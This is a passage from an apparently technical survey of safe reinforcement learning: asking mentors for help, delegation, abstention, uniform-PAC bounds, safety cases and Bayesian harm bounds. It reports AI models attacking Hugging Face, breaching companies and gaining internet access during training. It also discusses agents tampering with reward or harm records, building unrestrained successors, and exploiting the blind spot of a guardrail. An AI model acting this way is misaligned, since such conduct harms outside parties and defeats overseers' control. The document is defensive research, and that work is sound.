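Plaut and colleagues make avoiding catastrophe the objective itself. In their model, the payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding it over the whole run is the product

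μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

If the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and it is always 0.999, the agent has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 steps but only a 37% chance for 1,000. For a 95% chance over 1,000 steps, the risk of catastrophe per step must average no more than about 1 in 19,500.

The agent may ask a mentor for help, and the mentor then shows what they would do in the present situation. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's own. Plaut and colleagues require both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the length of the run, T, grows.

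Total risk can shrink as T grows, even though risk can only accumulate during a run. T is the planned length of the run, which the agent knows at the start, so an agent preparing for a longer run can lower its total risk by asking more questions overall, though on a smaller share of steps.

The agent never observes the payoffs. People can see whether a catastrophe has happened, but not how likely it was. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers, and it needs a way to apply them to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that when the agent is in situation x, following the mentor's advice for situation x′ reduces the payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

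Suppose L is 0.001 per point on the kidney scale, and the doctor has recommended the standard treatment for a patient with a score of 40. If the agent gives the same treatment to a patient with a score of 42, the extra risk is at most 0.002.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, if the number of questions an agent asks grows more slowly than T, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

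The construction places each patient on a scale from 0 to 1 and divides the scale into many equal sections. In each section, one of two treatments is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing which treatment is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe one in the next.

With a million patients, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections contain no question. The agent has to guess in those sections, and it guesses wrong for about 450,000 patients. If L = 1, a wrong guess has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, but over all the wrong guesses the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

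The construction works because the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated. The agent can succeed if it knows that the rule belongs to a sufficiently simple class, such as rules that give A to everyone whose kidney score is above some threshold. The formal condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is, and that the situations are not too concentrated in a few places. If an opponent can choose every situation exactly, the class has to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

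Plaut and colleagues' algorithm has two parts:

1. It gives each candidate rule a weight and proposes the action of a rule drawn according to these weights. At random times it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every rule that would have answered differently.
2. Before it acts, it looks for the most similar earlier case in which the mentor recommended the proposed action. If even that case is too different, it asks the mentor.

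The first part limits the number of mistakes and the second limits the harm from each one. If the agent makes at most 100 mistakes and each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, the total extra risk is at most 0.01.

For situations described by one number, the bound on regret is of order T^(−1/3) and the bound on questions is of order T^(5/6). With a million patients (T = 10^6), ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are an extra risk of 0.01 and 100,000 questions, or one question for every ten patients.

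### From survival to high reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by the same research group, extends the result to reward. The task never restarts, some actions are irreversible, and the agent may never see the same state twice. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and then follow their own paths. An agent that enters Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven therefore has a regret of T − 1.

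The proof divides regret into two parts. One comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches. The other comes from reaching worse states than the mentor would. The first part is small because the agent rarely departs from the mentor's advice, and only in familiar situations.

The second part is harder to bound. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour does not depend on how catastrophe is defined, and the same run meets the safety bound for every admissible definition. In effect, the proof uses a definition that penalizes the agent for moving away from the states the mentor would reach. If the total safety regret is at most R, the shortfall in reward is at most (T + 1)·R.

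With states described by n numbers, R is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). Multiplying by T gives a limit on regret of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

and the number of questions has a limit with the same exponent. The table compares two values of n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | One number (n = 1) | Ten numbers (n = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of T | 3/4 | 21/22 |
| Limit on regret after a million steps | 32,000 | 534,000 |
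| Limit on average loss per step after a million steps | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Steps until that average falls to 0.1 | 10,000 | 10²² |

The exponent rises with n because the agent has to ask about states throughout the space. On a scale from 0 to 1, ten evenly spaced questions leave gaps of 0.1. If each state consists of ten such numbers, the same spacing takes ten billion questions. A medical record usually contains more than ten numbers, so for the clinic the guarantee mainly proves that this kind of safe learning is possible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use.

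The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar two states are. If the doctor recommended treatment A for an earlier patient who looks similar to the current one but has a different disease, the agent will follow that advice without asking. Detecting unfamiliar cases reliably is still an open problem. The agent currently learns only by asking, and the paper suggests that a set of earlier records could greatly reduce the number of questions.

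### Delegating to an advisor

An agent that imitates its mentor cannot be expected to do much better than the mentor. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, removes this limitation for tasks with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses about the world. The agent can delegate an action to an advisor, and Kosoy proves a regret bound that does not require resets or an environment free of traps.

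The agent gives each hypothesis a probability, picks one at random according to these probabilities, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. This is a known method called posterior sampling. Kosoy adds a routine that decides when an action is too uncertain to take without help. In that case the advisor acts, and the advisor's choice gives the agent evidence about which actions are safe.

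Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, requires the advisor to avoid catastrophic actions and to take a nearly optimal action with some positive probability. Suppose that each month a careful doctor has a 90% chance of giving the chronic patient a mediocre safe drug and a 10% chance of giving an excellent safe one. After delegating to the doctor for 29 months, the agent has a 95% chance of having seen the excellent drug at least once. It can then learn that this drug is better and give it every month, which the doctor never did.

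In Heaven or Hell, an agent whose advisor knows the cure can solve the problem in one step by delegating the first dose to the advisor, and the patient recovers. If the advisor doesn't know which drug is the cure, the condition fails and the original argument applies again.

The post also covers "corrupt" states, in which the reward and the advisor are both no longer reliable. An agent might enter one by tampering with the equipment that records cures, for example. The algorithm treats these states as traps with zero reward, and the agent learns to avoid them provided that the advisor's own actions never lead from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one.

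Kosoy's algorithm must be tuned in advance to how far ahead the agent should plan. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of states, according to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, so it would be of little use for a task with a different state for every patient.

### Handing over when the expected value falls

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses an agent's pessimism to decide when a mentor should take over. It starts from AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximizes its expected reward. Ebtekar and Cohen make this agent believe that a large negative reward, −L, is possible, although the real rewards always lie between 0 and 1.

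After a long period of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. If it assigns probability q to receiving a reward of −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)·q. A mentor takes over whenever this value is −1 or below. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to make the mentor take over.

New kinds of events reduce the value because past data cannot rule out that they lead to disaster. If nobody has ever given a drug, the data fit a world in which the first dose brings −L from then on. The agent favours simple hypotheses, so it gives more weight to such worlds when the event has a short description. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never cause an event before a mentor does if a program of K bits can recognize the event and L is at least 2^(K + C) for some constant C.

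A mentor in this scheme needs to know only one safe action at a time, whereas the human overseers in Saunders and colleagues' experiments had to recognize every catastrophic action the agent proposed.

Protection against more complicated events has a high price. An event whose description is 10 bits longer needs an L about 1,000 times as large. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove a limit on the expected number of steps on which the low value triggers a handover:

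L · ln(1/w) / (1 − γ),

where w is the agent's initial weight for the true environment and γ is the discount factor. This limit does not depend on the length of the run. However, with L = 999, γ = 0.99 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, it is about 6.9 million steps.

Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from their strategies. These takeovers become rarer but longer. With γ = 0.99, the formulas imply that after a million steps each takeover lasts about 230 steps, and the agent acts independently for roughly 100 steps between takeovers. Mentors are then in control about 70% of the time. This share falls to about 26% after a billion steps and eventually to zero.

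The agent's expected future reward is nearly as high as the best mentor's at all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. This comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so, like asymptotic optimality, it ignores past errors. The protection against traps comes from the separate result about new events.

That result doesn't distinguish harmful events from beneficial ones. If curing a disease would require something that no mentor has ever done, the agent might not do it. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent could build a successor without its restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop. A practical version would need an approximation that computers can run, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not yet tested one.

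### Learning when to do nothing

Some deployed agents may have no mentor to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can abstain instead. The agent already has a policy that works in ordinary cases, and in each new case it either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives at most 1 but can cause an arbitrarily large loss.

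Liaw and Plaut measure how unusual a case is by its distance from the most ordinary one. The policy's reward is positive in the ordinary case and changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If very unusual cases are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that acts on the first case no matter how unusual it is can have an infinite expected loss. But caution doesn't help if every case is extremely unusual. The agent may then miss out on a point each time it abstains, and it has no safe way to find out whether acting would have earned that point.

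The algorithm acts only within a trusted region of radius ln T and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and acts in a cell until the results show that acting there does harm. For T = 1,000,000 the radius is about 14, so with L = 1 a single action can lose at most about 14 points.

For any fixed distribution of cases, the average regret shrinks to zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret within the region is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)), where n is the number of figures that describe a case. The exponent is 2/3 for n = 1 and 11/12 for n = 10. Abstaining outside the region adds at most one point of regret for each unusual case.

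The algorithm avoids only errors that are too large to make up for within T steps. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, since a loss of 1,000 points is disastrous over 100 cases but minor over a billion. They suggest an alternative model with trap states, which the agent can never leave. Abstaining must also be safe when the agent chooses it. A surgical robot can decline an operation beforehand, but stopping halfway through might kill the patient.

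### Whether the mentor is safe and knows enough

The methods that use a mentor all rely on the mentor to avoid traps. Plaut and colleagues say that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such person exists. This condition is hard to meet over long runs. A doctor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a fatal mistake in each decision has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without one, but only a 0.005% chance of getting through 100,000.

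With such a mentor, low regret is little evidence of safety. An agent that was certain to cause a catastrophe within 100,000 decisions would have a regret of only 0.00005, the difference between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's chance, which is zero. In a later presentation of their work, Plaut and colleagues define regret as the difference between the logarithms of the two chances, which would make this agent's regret infinite.

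The mentor's ignorance can be as harmful as carelessness. Suppose the doctor doesn't know that treatment A damages some patients' kidneys a year later, and recommends it to everyone. Plaut and colleagues' agent will copy the recommendation. Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee no longer prevents the agent from causing the damage, because a mentor has caused it first. The doctor also fails Kosoy's condition that the advisor avoid catastrophic actions. Kosoy concedes that this condition is unrealistic for humans, and that it rules out using the method to prevent catastrophes that people cannot already avoid.

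A busy clinic might train a model to predict the doctor's choices and use it as the mentor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that keeping an agent close to a learned prediction of a trusted policy does not reliably keep its behaviour safe. In a situation the doctor has never faced, the model has to treat many actions as possible, including some the doctor would never take.

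A more general objection to this research is that a capable agent seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe by accident, and the greater danger may be an agent that deliberately pursues the wrong goal. But deliberate harm can also result from ignorance. An agent that tampers with its own reward signal does so because it is wrong about which rewards are genuine. If it treats this as uncertain and the stakes are high, it will delegate.

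Something similar applies to a hypothesis that predicts correctly for years and then would mislead the agent at one critical moment. At that moment it disagrees with other plausible hypotheses about an irreversible action, so the agent asks the advisor. The advisor's choice then counts as evidence against the misleading hypothesis.

This defence works only if the agent's hypotheses include one close enough to the truth. One response is that any highly capable agent needs a rich set of hypotheses anyway, including good models of people. It is still unclear whether hypotheses good enough for capable behaviour are also good enough for safe behaviour.

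The advisor may also fail to recognize a dangerous plan. Suppose the agent builds a complicated device that will copy itself without limit, and the advisor doesn't understand what it does. A cautious advisor would never build a device they did not understand, so an agent limited to actions the advisor might take could not build it either. To keep this limit from ruling out every ambitious plan, the advisor could write down the reasons for each complicated step, and the agent would have to give reasons of the same kind. The agent could still present only the arguments in favour of its plan.

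Delegation is currently close to having a careful person review every action, except that the agent learns to predict most of the reviews. This could save the reviewer a lot of time, because a doctor who answers one question in a hundred can supervise far more patients than one who checks every prescription. But the doctor would have to be right about the unfamiliar cases the agent refers, and the doctor's usual record may not predict their accuracy on those.

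## Large neural networks and language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by reading and writing text and using software tools. Its state is everything it has read and written so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, the number of possible texts of 1,000 fragments has about 4,700 digits. Any bound that grows with the number of states is vacuous for such an agent. Counting visits to each state wouldn't help either, because the agent would almost never see the same state twice.

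The agent therefore has to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. It does this through function approximation, which means fitting a function that calculates values from features of the state. The function may be a weighted sum of ten patient measurements or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers.

### What the proofs assume about the function

Proofs for function approximation usually assume that the true values belong to a particular class of functions, such as all weighted sums of the given features. If they don't, the agent can't learn them exactly, no matter how much data it has.

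Many proofs also require the class to be closed under the Bellman update, the calculation at the heart of working backwards from the last step:

new value of an action = expected reward + expected value of the best action in the next state.

Closure, or Bellman completeness, means that applying the Bellman update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. The agent needs this because it applies the update to its own estimates, so an error at a late step passes to all earlier steps.

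Suppose treatment takes two visits, and the agent can estimate values only as straight-line functions of the patient's kidney score, which runs from 0 to 100. At the second visit, the standard treatment cures 60% of patients at every score, while a new drug's cure rate rises evenly from 0% at a score of 0 to 100% at a score of 100. Straight lines fit both treatments exactly. The first visit is only an examination, so its value is the cure rate of the better treatment at the second. This value is 0.60 up to a score of 60 and rises from there. Because its graph bends, every straight line misses it by at least 0.12 at some score.

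More data doesn't reduce this error, but it narrows the confidence intervals. With data from enough patients, the intervals around the fitted line no longer contain the true value at some scores, and certificates based on them would be false. Adding bent lines to the class would fix this case, but closure would then also have to hold for the updates of all the bent lines. A larger class can therefore contain the true values and still not be closed.

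### A guarantee for linear problems

He, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved the first uniform-PAC bound for an agent of this type. They assume that d known features determine both the rewards and the transition probabilities:

expected reward = φ(s, a) · μ

probability of next state s′ = φ(s, a) · θ(s′).

Here φ(s, a) is the list of d features for taking action a in state s, and the agent has to learn μ and θ. For example, the features might be the known proportions of patients who follow each of d courses of a disease under a given treatment, and the agent would have to learn what happens in each course. Under this assumption, the expected value of any function of the next state is a weighted sum of the features, so closure holds automatically.

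The FLUTE algorithm has a gap above ε in at most about d³H⁵/ε² episodes, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps per episode. This bound holds for all ε at once and doesn't depend on the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is 12.5 million episodes for 10 features, 5 steps and ε = 0.5. With 1,000 features, which is still modest for a neural network, it is 12.5 trillion.

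The main difficulty was again the widening of intervals with time. OFUL, an earlier algorithm for tasks with one decision, has this problem because it fits a single formula to all past data. He and colleagues instead sort the data into levels. Each new observation goes into the first level whose data leave the prediction more uncertain than that level's threshold. The threshold is 1/2 for the first level, 1/4 for the second, and so on. Each observation reduces the uncertainty in its level, so every level eventually stops receiving data, and the factor that widens its intervals stops growing. The agent calculates an upper bound from each level and uses the smallest.

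A deep network learns its features as it trains, so nobody can know in advance that they satisfy the linear assumption. Steier says that closure can rarely be checked in practice. He considers the most pressing gap in this part of the theory to be the lack of uniform-PAC guarantees for very large function classes under conditions that data can confirm. His residual test, described earlier, can expose a poor fit but cannot establish a good one, because it examines only the states that a random policy reaches, and a language-model agent that picked its words at random would hardly ever reach a state that matters.

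Old records have a similar limitation. The theory measures how well they cover the states that a new policy would visit. Steier notes that if the records miss some of those states entirely, the agent cannot reliably improve its policy without further assumptions, no matter how simple the function class is.

### Disagreement and logged data

Without a valid bound, designers use signals that tend to rise with the error, such as disagreement between networks. They train several networks from different starting points and treat the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty, as ActSafe did for its camera-guided robots. Networks that have seen few examples of a situation tend to make different guesses about it, so disagreement can reveal a lack of data, but not a mistake that all the networks share. In the two-visit example, five models that each fitted a straight line to a million patients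 would agree almost perfectly, but all five would be wrong by at least 0.12 at some score.

ActSafe's results with those robots suggest that disagreement is useful, but they come from tests of the whole method and don't show how closely disagreement followed the true error.

Designers can also estimate a new policy's return from logged data, usually with importance sampling, but long texts make the weights extreme. If the new policy makes each of 1,000 recorded word fragments 1% more likely than the old policy did, that episode's weight is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. A handful of such episodes can therefore determine the estimate. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biased. Steier recommends estimating coverage first and not deploying the policy if coverage is poor.

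Developers of language models mostly rely on tests, which can miss what happens in longer use. In a July 2026 post on long-running models, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a new model after incidents that its earlier evaluations had missed. It concluded that tests should match the mix and length of tasks in real use. It then built new tests from the failures it had observed, and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in production. This is encouraging evidence for tests based on real incidents, but it comes from the developer, and such tests can be built only after something has gone wrong.

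### When training is not a simulation

Deep reinforcement learning researchers usually ignore losses during training, because the agent practises in a simulator and only the final policy matters. A simulated robot can fall 10,000 times without breaking anything. A language-model agent practises on real computers with real programs, so its mistakes are harmless only while barriers stop its actions from reaching other people's systems.

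In 2026 those barriers failed several times. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that an OpenAI model targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. The magazine also reported Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had breached three companies during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how, in August, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

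On 20 September, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access during training. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, but told reporters that it had made the decision independently of any safety incidents.

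A bound on the gap would not have addressed these losses, because an agent that completes its task by attacking someone else's system may earn full reward.

A loss budget is also difficult to apply. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi argues that some interference with others during training would be acceptable if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did so. He considers the situation very different if the damage could be unlimited. Sean Heelan, whom he quotes, thinks a company should train this way only if it can guarantee no interference with public infrastructure or other businesses.

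Their disagreement resembles the choice between a cumulative budget and a limit of zero on harm. A budget works only if someone can put a figure on the most damage an agent could do. The clinic could save up for its first trial of a new treatment because it could lose at most 0.54 cures on one patient. Without such a figure, no amount of saving can guarantee that the agent will stay within its budget.

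### Safety cases for training runs

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines that would ideally amount to a "safety case" for each training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use. They call for training that doesn't reward misbehaviour, containment, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. thezvi's summary also lists written dissents, plans for returning to an earlier version, an account of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

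| | Policy certificate | OpenAI's proposed safety case |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The return or the gap of one policy in one episode | The risk of harm from misaligned actions during a whole training run |
| When people know it | Before each episode, with new figures each time | Before the run, with monitoring during it |
| Confidence | At least 1 − δ over all episodes, if the model's assumptions hold | The judgement of senior staff on the evidence |
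| Decision | Let the agent act, replace its policy or collect more data | Approve, pause or roll back the run |

A safety case can cover harms that the reward leaves out, because the people writing it can include any harm they think of. But they may overlook some, and the argument has no equivalent of δ. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

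The missing number would be very hard to get from testing alone. Suppose a training run has a million episodes, and the developer wants 95% confidence that the chance of any serious incident during the run is at most 5%. If episodes are independent, the developer would need about 58 million test episodes without a serious incident. The tests would also have to use the same policy as the run, but training is meant to change the policy.

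thezvi would like an attempt to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it or the agent abandons it. This would also improve the statistics. If containment stops 99 attempts in 100, counting attempts gives the developer 100 times as many observations. To turn them into a bound on harm, the developer would still need to know how often containment fails, and a more capable model might defeat it more often.

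According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It had also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access because it could not yet fully rely on them to act as people intend.

Some of the added protection works only after an agent has started to misbehave. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If a critical security boundary has likely been violated, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. IT之家 adds that a central control can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures limit how long an incident lasts but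 not how much damage the agent does in that time.

On 1 December, InfoCom reported a broader OpenAI proposal that would require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI suggests defining the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code.

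*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) states that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one approach for an AI agent that might sabotage research inside an AI company. Developers would train the agent to be honest by having another system point out flaws in its answers. The safety argument depends on guarantees about exploration. Like the clinic's greedy agent, a system that never tries an honest answer in some situation cannot learn that honesty would earn more reward there.

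In sketches of safety cases, Anthropic says that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives such a bound for single actions by an idealized learner. The learner considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a prior weight, which reflects how plausible it was before any data, and a posterior weight, which also reflects how well it predicted the data. Before an action, the learner gets a probability of harm from each theory. The average of these probabilities can be too low if the true theory has little weight, so Bengio and colleagues use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

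The method ranks theories from highest to lowest posterior weight and counts a theory as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories.

Suppose a clinic considers three theories about how often treatment A injures patients and gives them equal prior weights. The true rate is 10%, but none of the first 20 patients is injured, which happens 12% of the time. The table uses α = 0.015.

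| | At the start | After 10 patients | After 20 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of "A injures 1%" | 33% | 71% | 87% |
| Weight of "A injures 10%" | 33% | 27% | 13% |
| Weight of "A injures 30%" | 33% | 2.2% | 0.08% |
| Average predicted risk | 13.7% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Bound from plausible theories | 30% | 30% | 10% |

A clinic that accepted risks of up to 5% would approve A after ten patients if it used the average, although A's true risk is 10%. Using the bound instead would prevent this.

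The proof limits how far the true theory's weight can fall. One divided by this weight is positive and does not rise on average as data come in, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. If α is smaller than that product, the true theory stays on the list, and the highest probability given by any theory on the list is at least the true probability. In the clinic example, the prior weight is 1/3, so for δ = 0.05 the product is 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0167, and α = 0.015 is small enough.

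The bound holds for all actions at all times simultaneously, even though the agent's choices influence its data. If the observations were independent draws from one fixed distribution, the learner could compute a simpler bound from the single theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. That bound holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

The result requires the true theory to be on the initial list with some prior weight, which is the Bayesian version of a correctly specified model class. It also requires a definition of harm, as well as data that are informative about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work to collect. An agent might also tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. With a small enough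 α, both are likely to stay on the list, so if the theory that predicts harm counts tampering as harm, the system can try to prevent tampering before it first happens.

Unlike a policy certificate, this bound doesn't have to shrink. A theory under which treatment A is harmless to the first 1,000 patients and fatal to the next fits all the data up to that point. It loses no weight relative to the true theory, so if α is small enough, the theory stays on the list and blocks the treatment.

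Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a bandit problem with ten actions. Each action has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which of them add to the reward. An episode ends in an explosion if a single reward exceeds a threshold, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. With only 1,024 possible lists, the program can calculate the weight of each one exactly. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated risk is too high.

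When α was near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. It rejected few actions when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so there is no guarantee for any α above about 0.001. At large values of α, the bound was usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50%, which are the ones it is most important to block.

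Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it permitted actions with a risk of up to 10%, because the risks accumulate over an episode of up to 25 steps.

To reduce excessive caution, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Ebtekar and Cohen's later agent also combines pessimism with a mentor.

The weights are also hard to calculate for realistic theories. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate them, but the proof doesn't cover that network's errors. They warn that the agent might learn to exploit those errors by proposing actions whose risk the network underestimates. The Atari agent did much the same when it found the one corner of the screen where its blocker failed.
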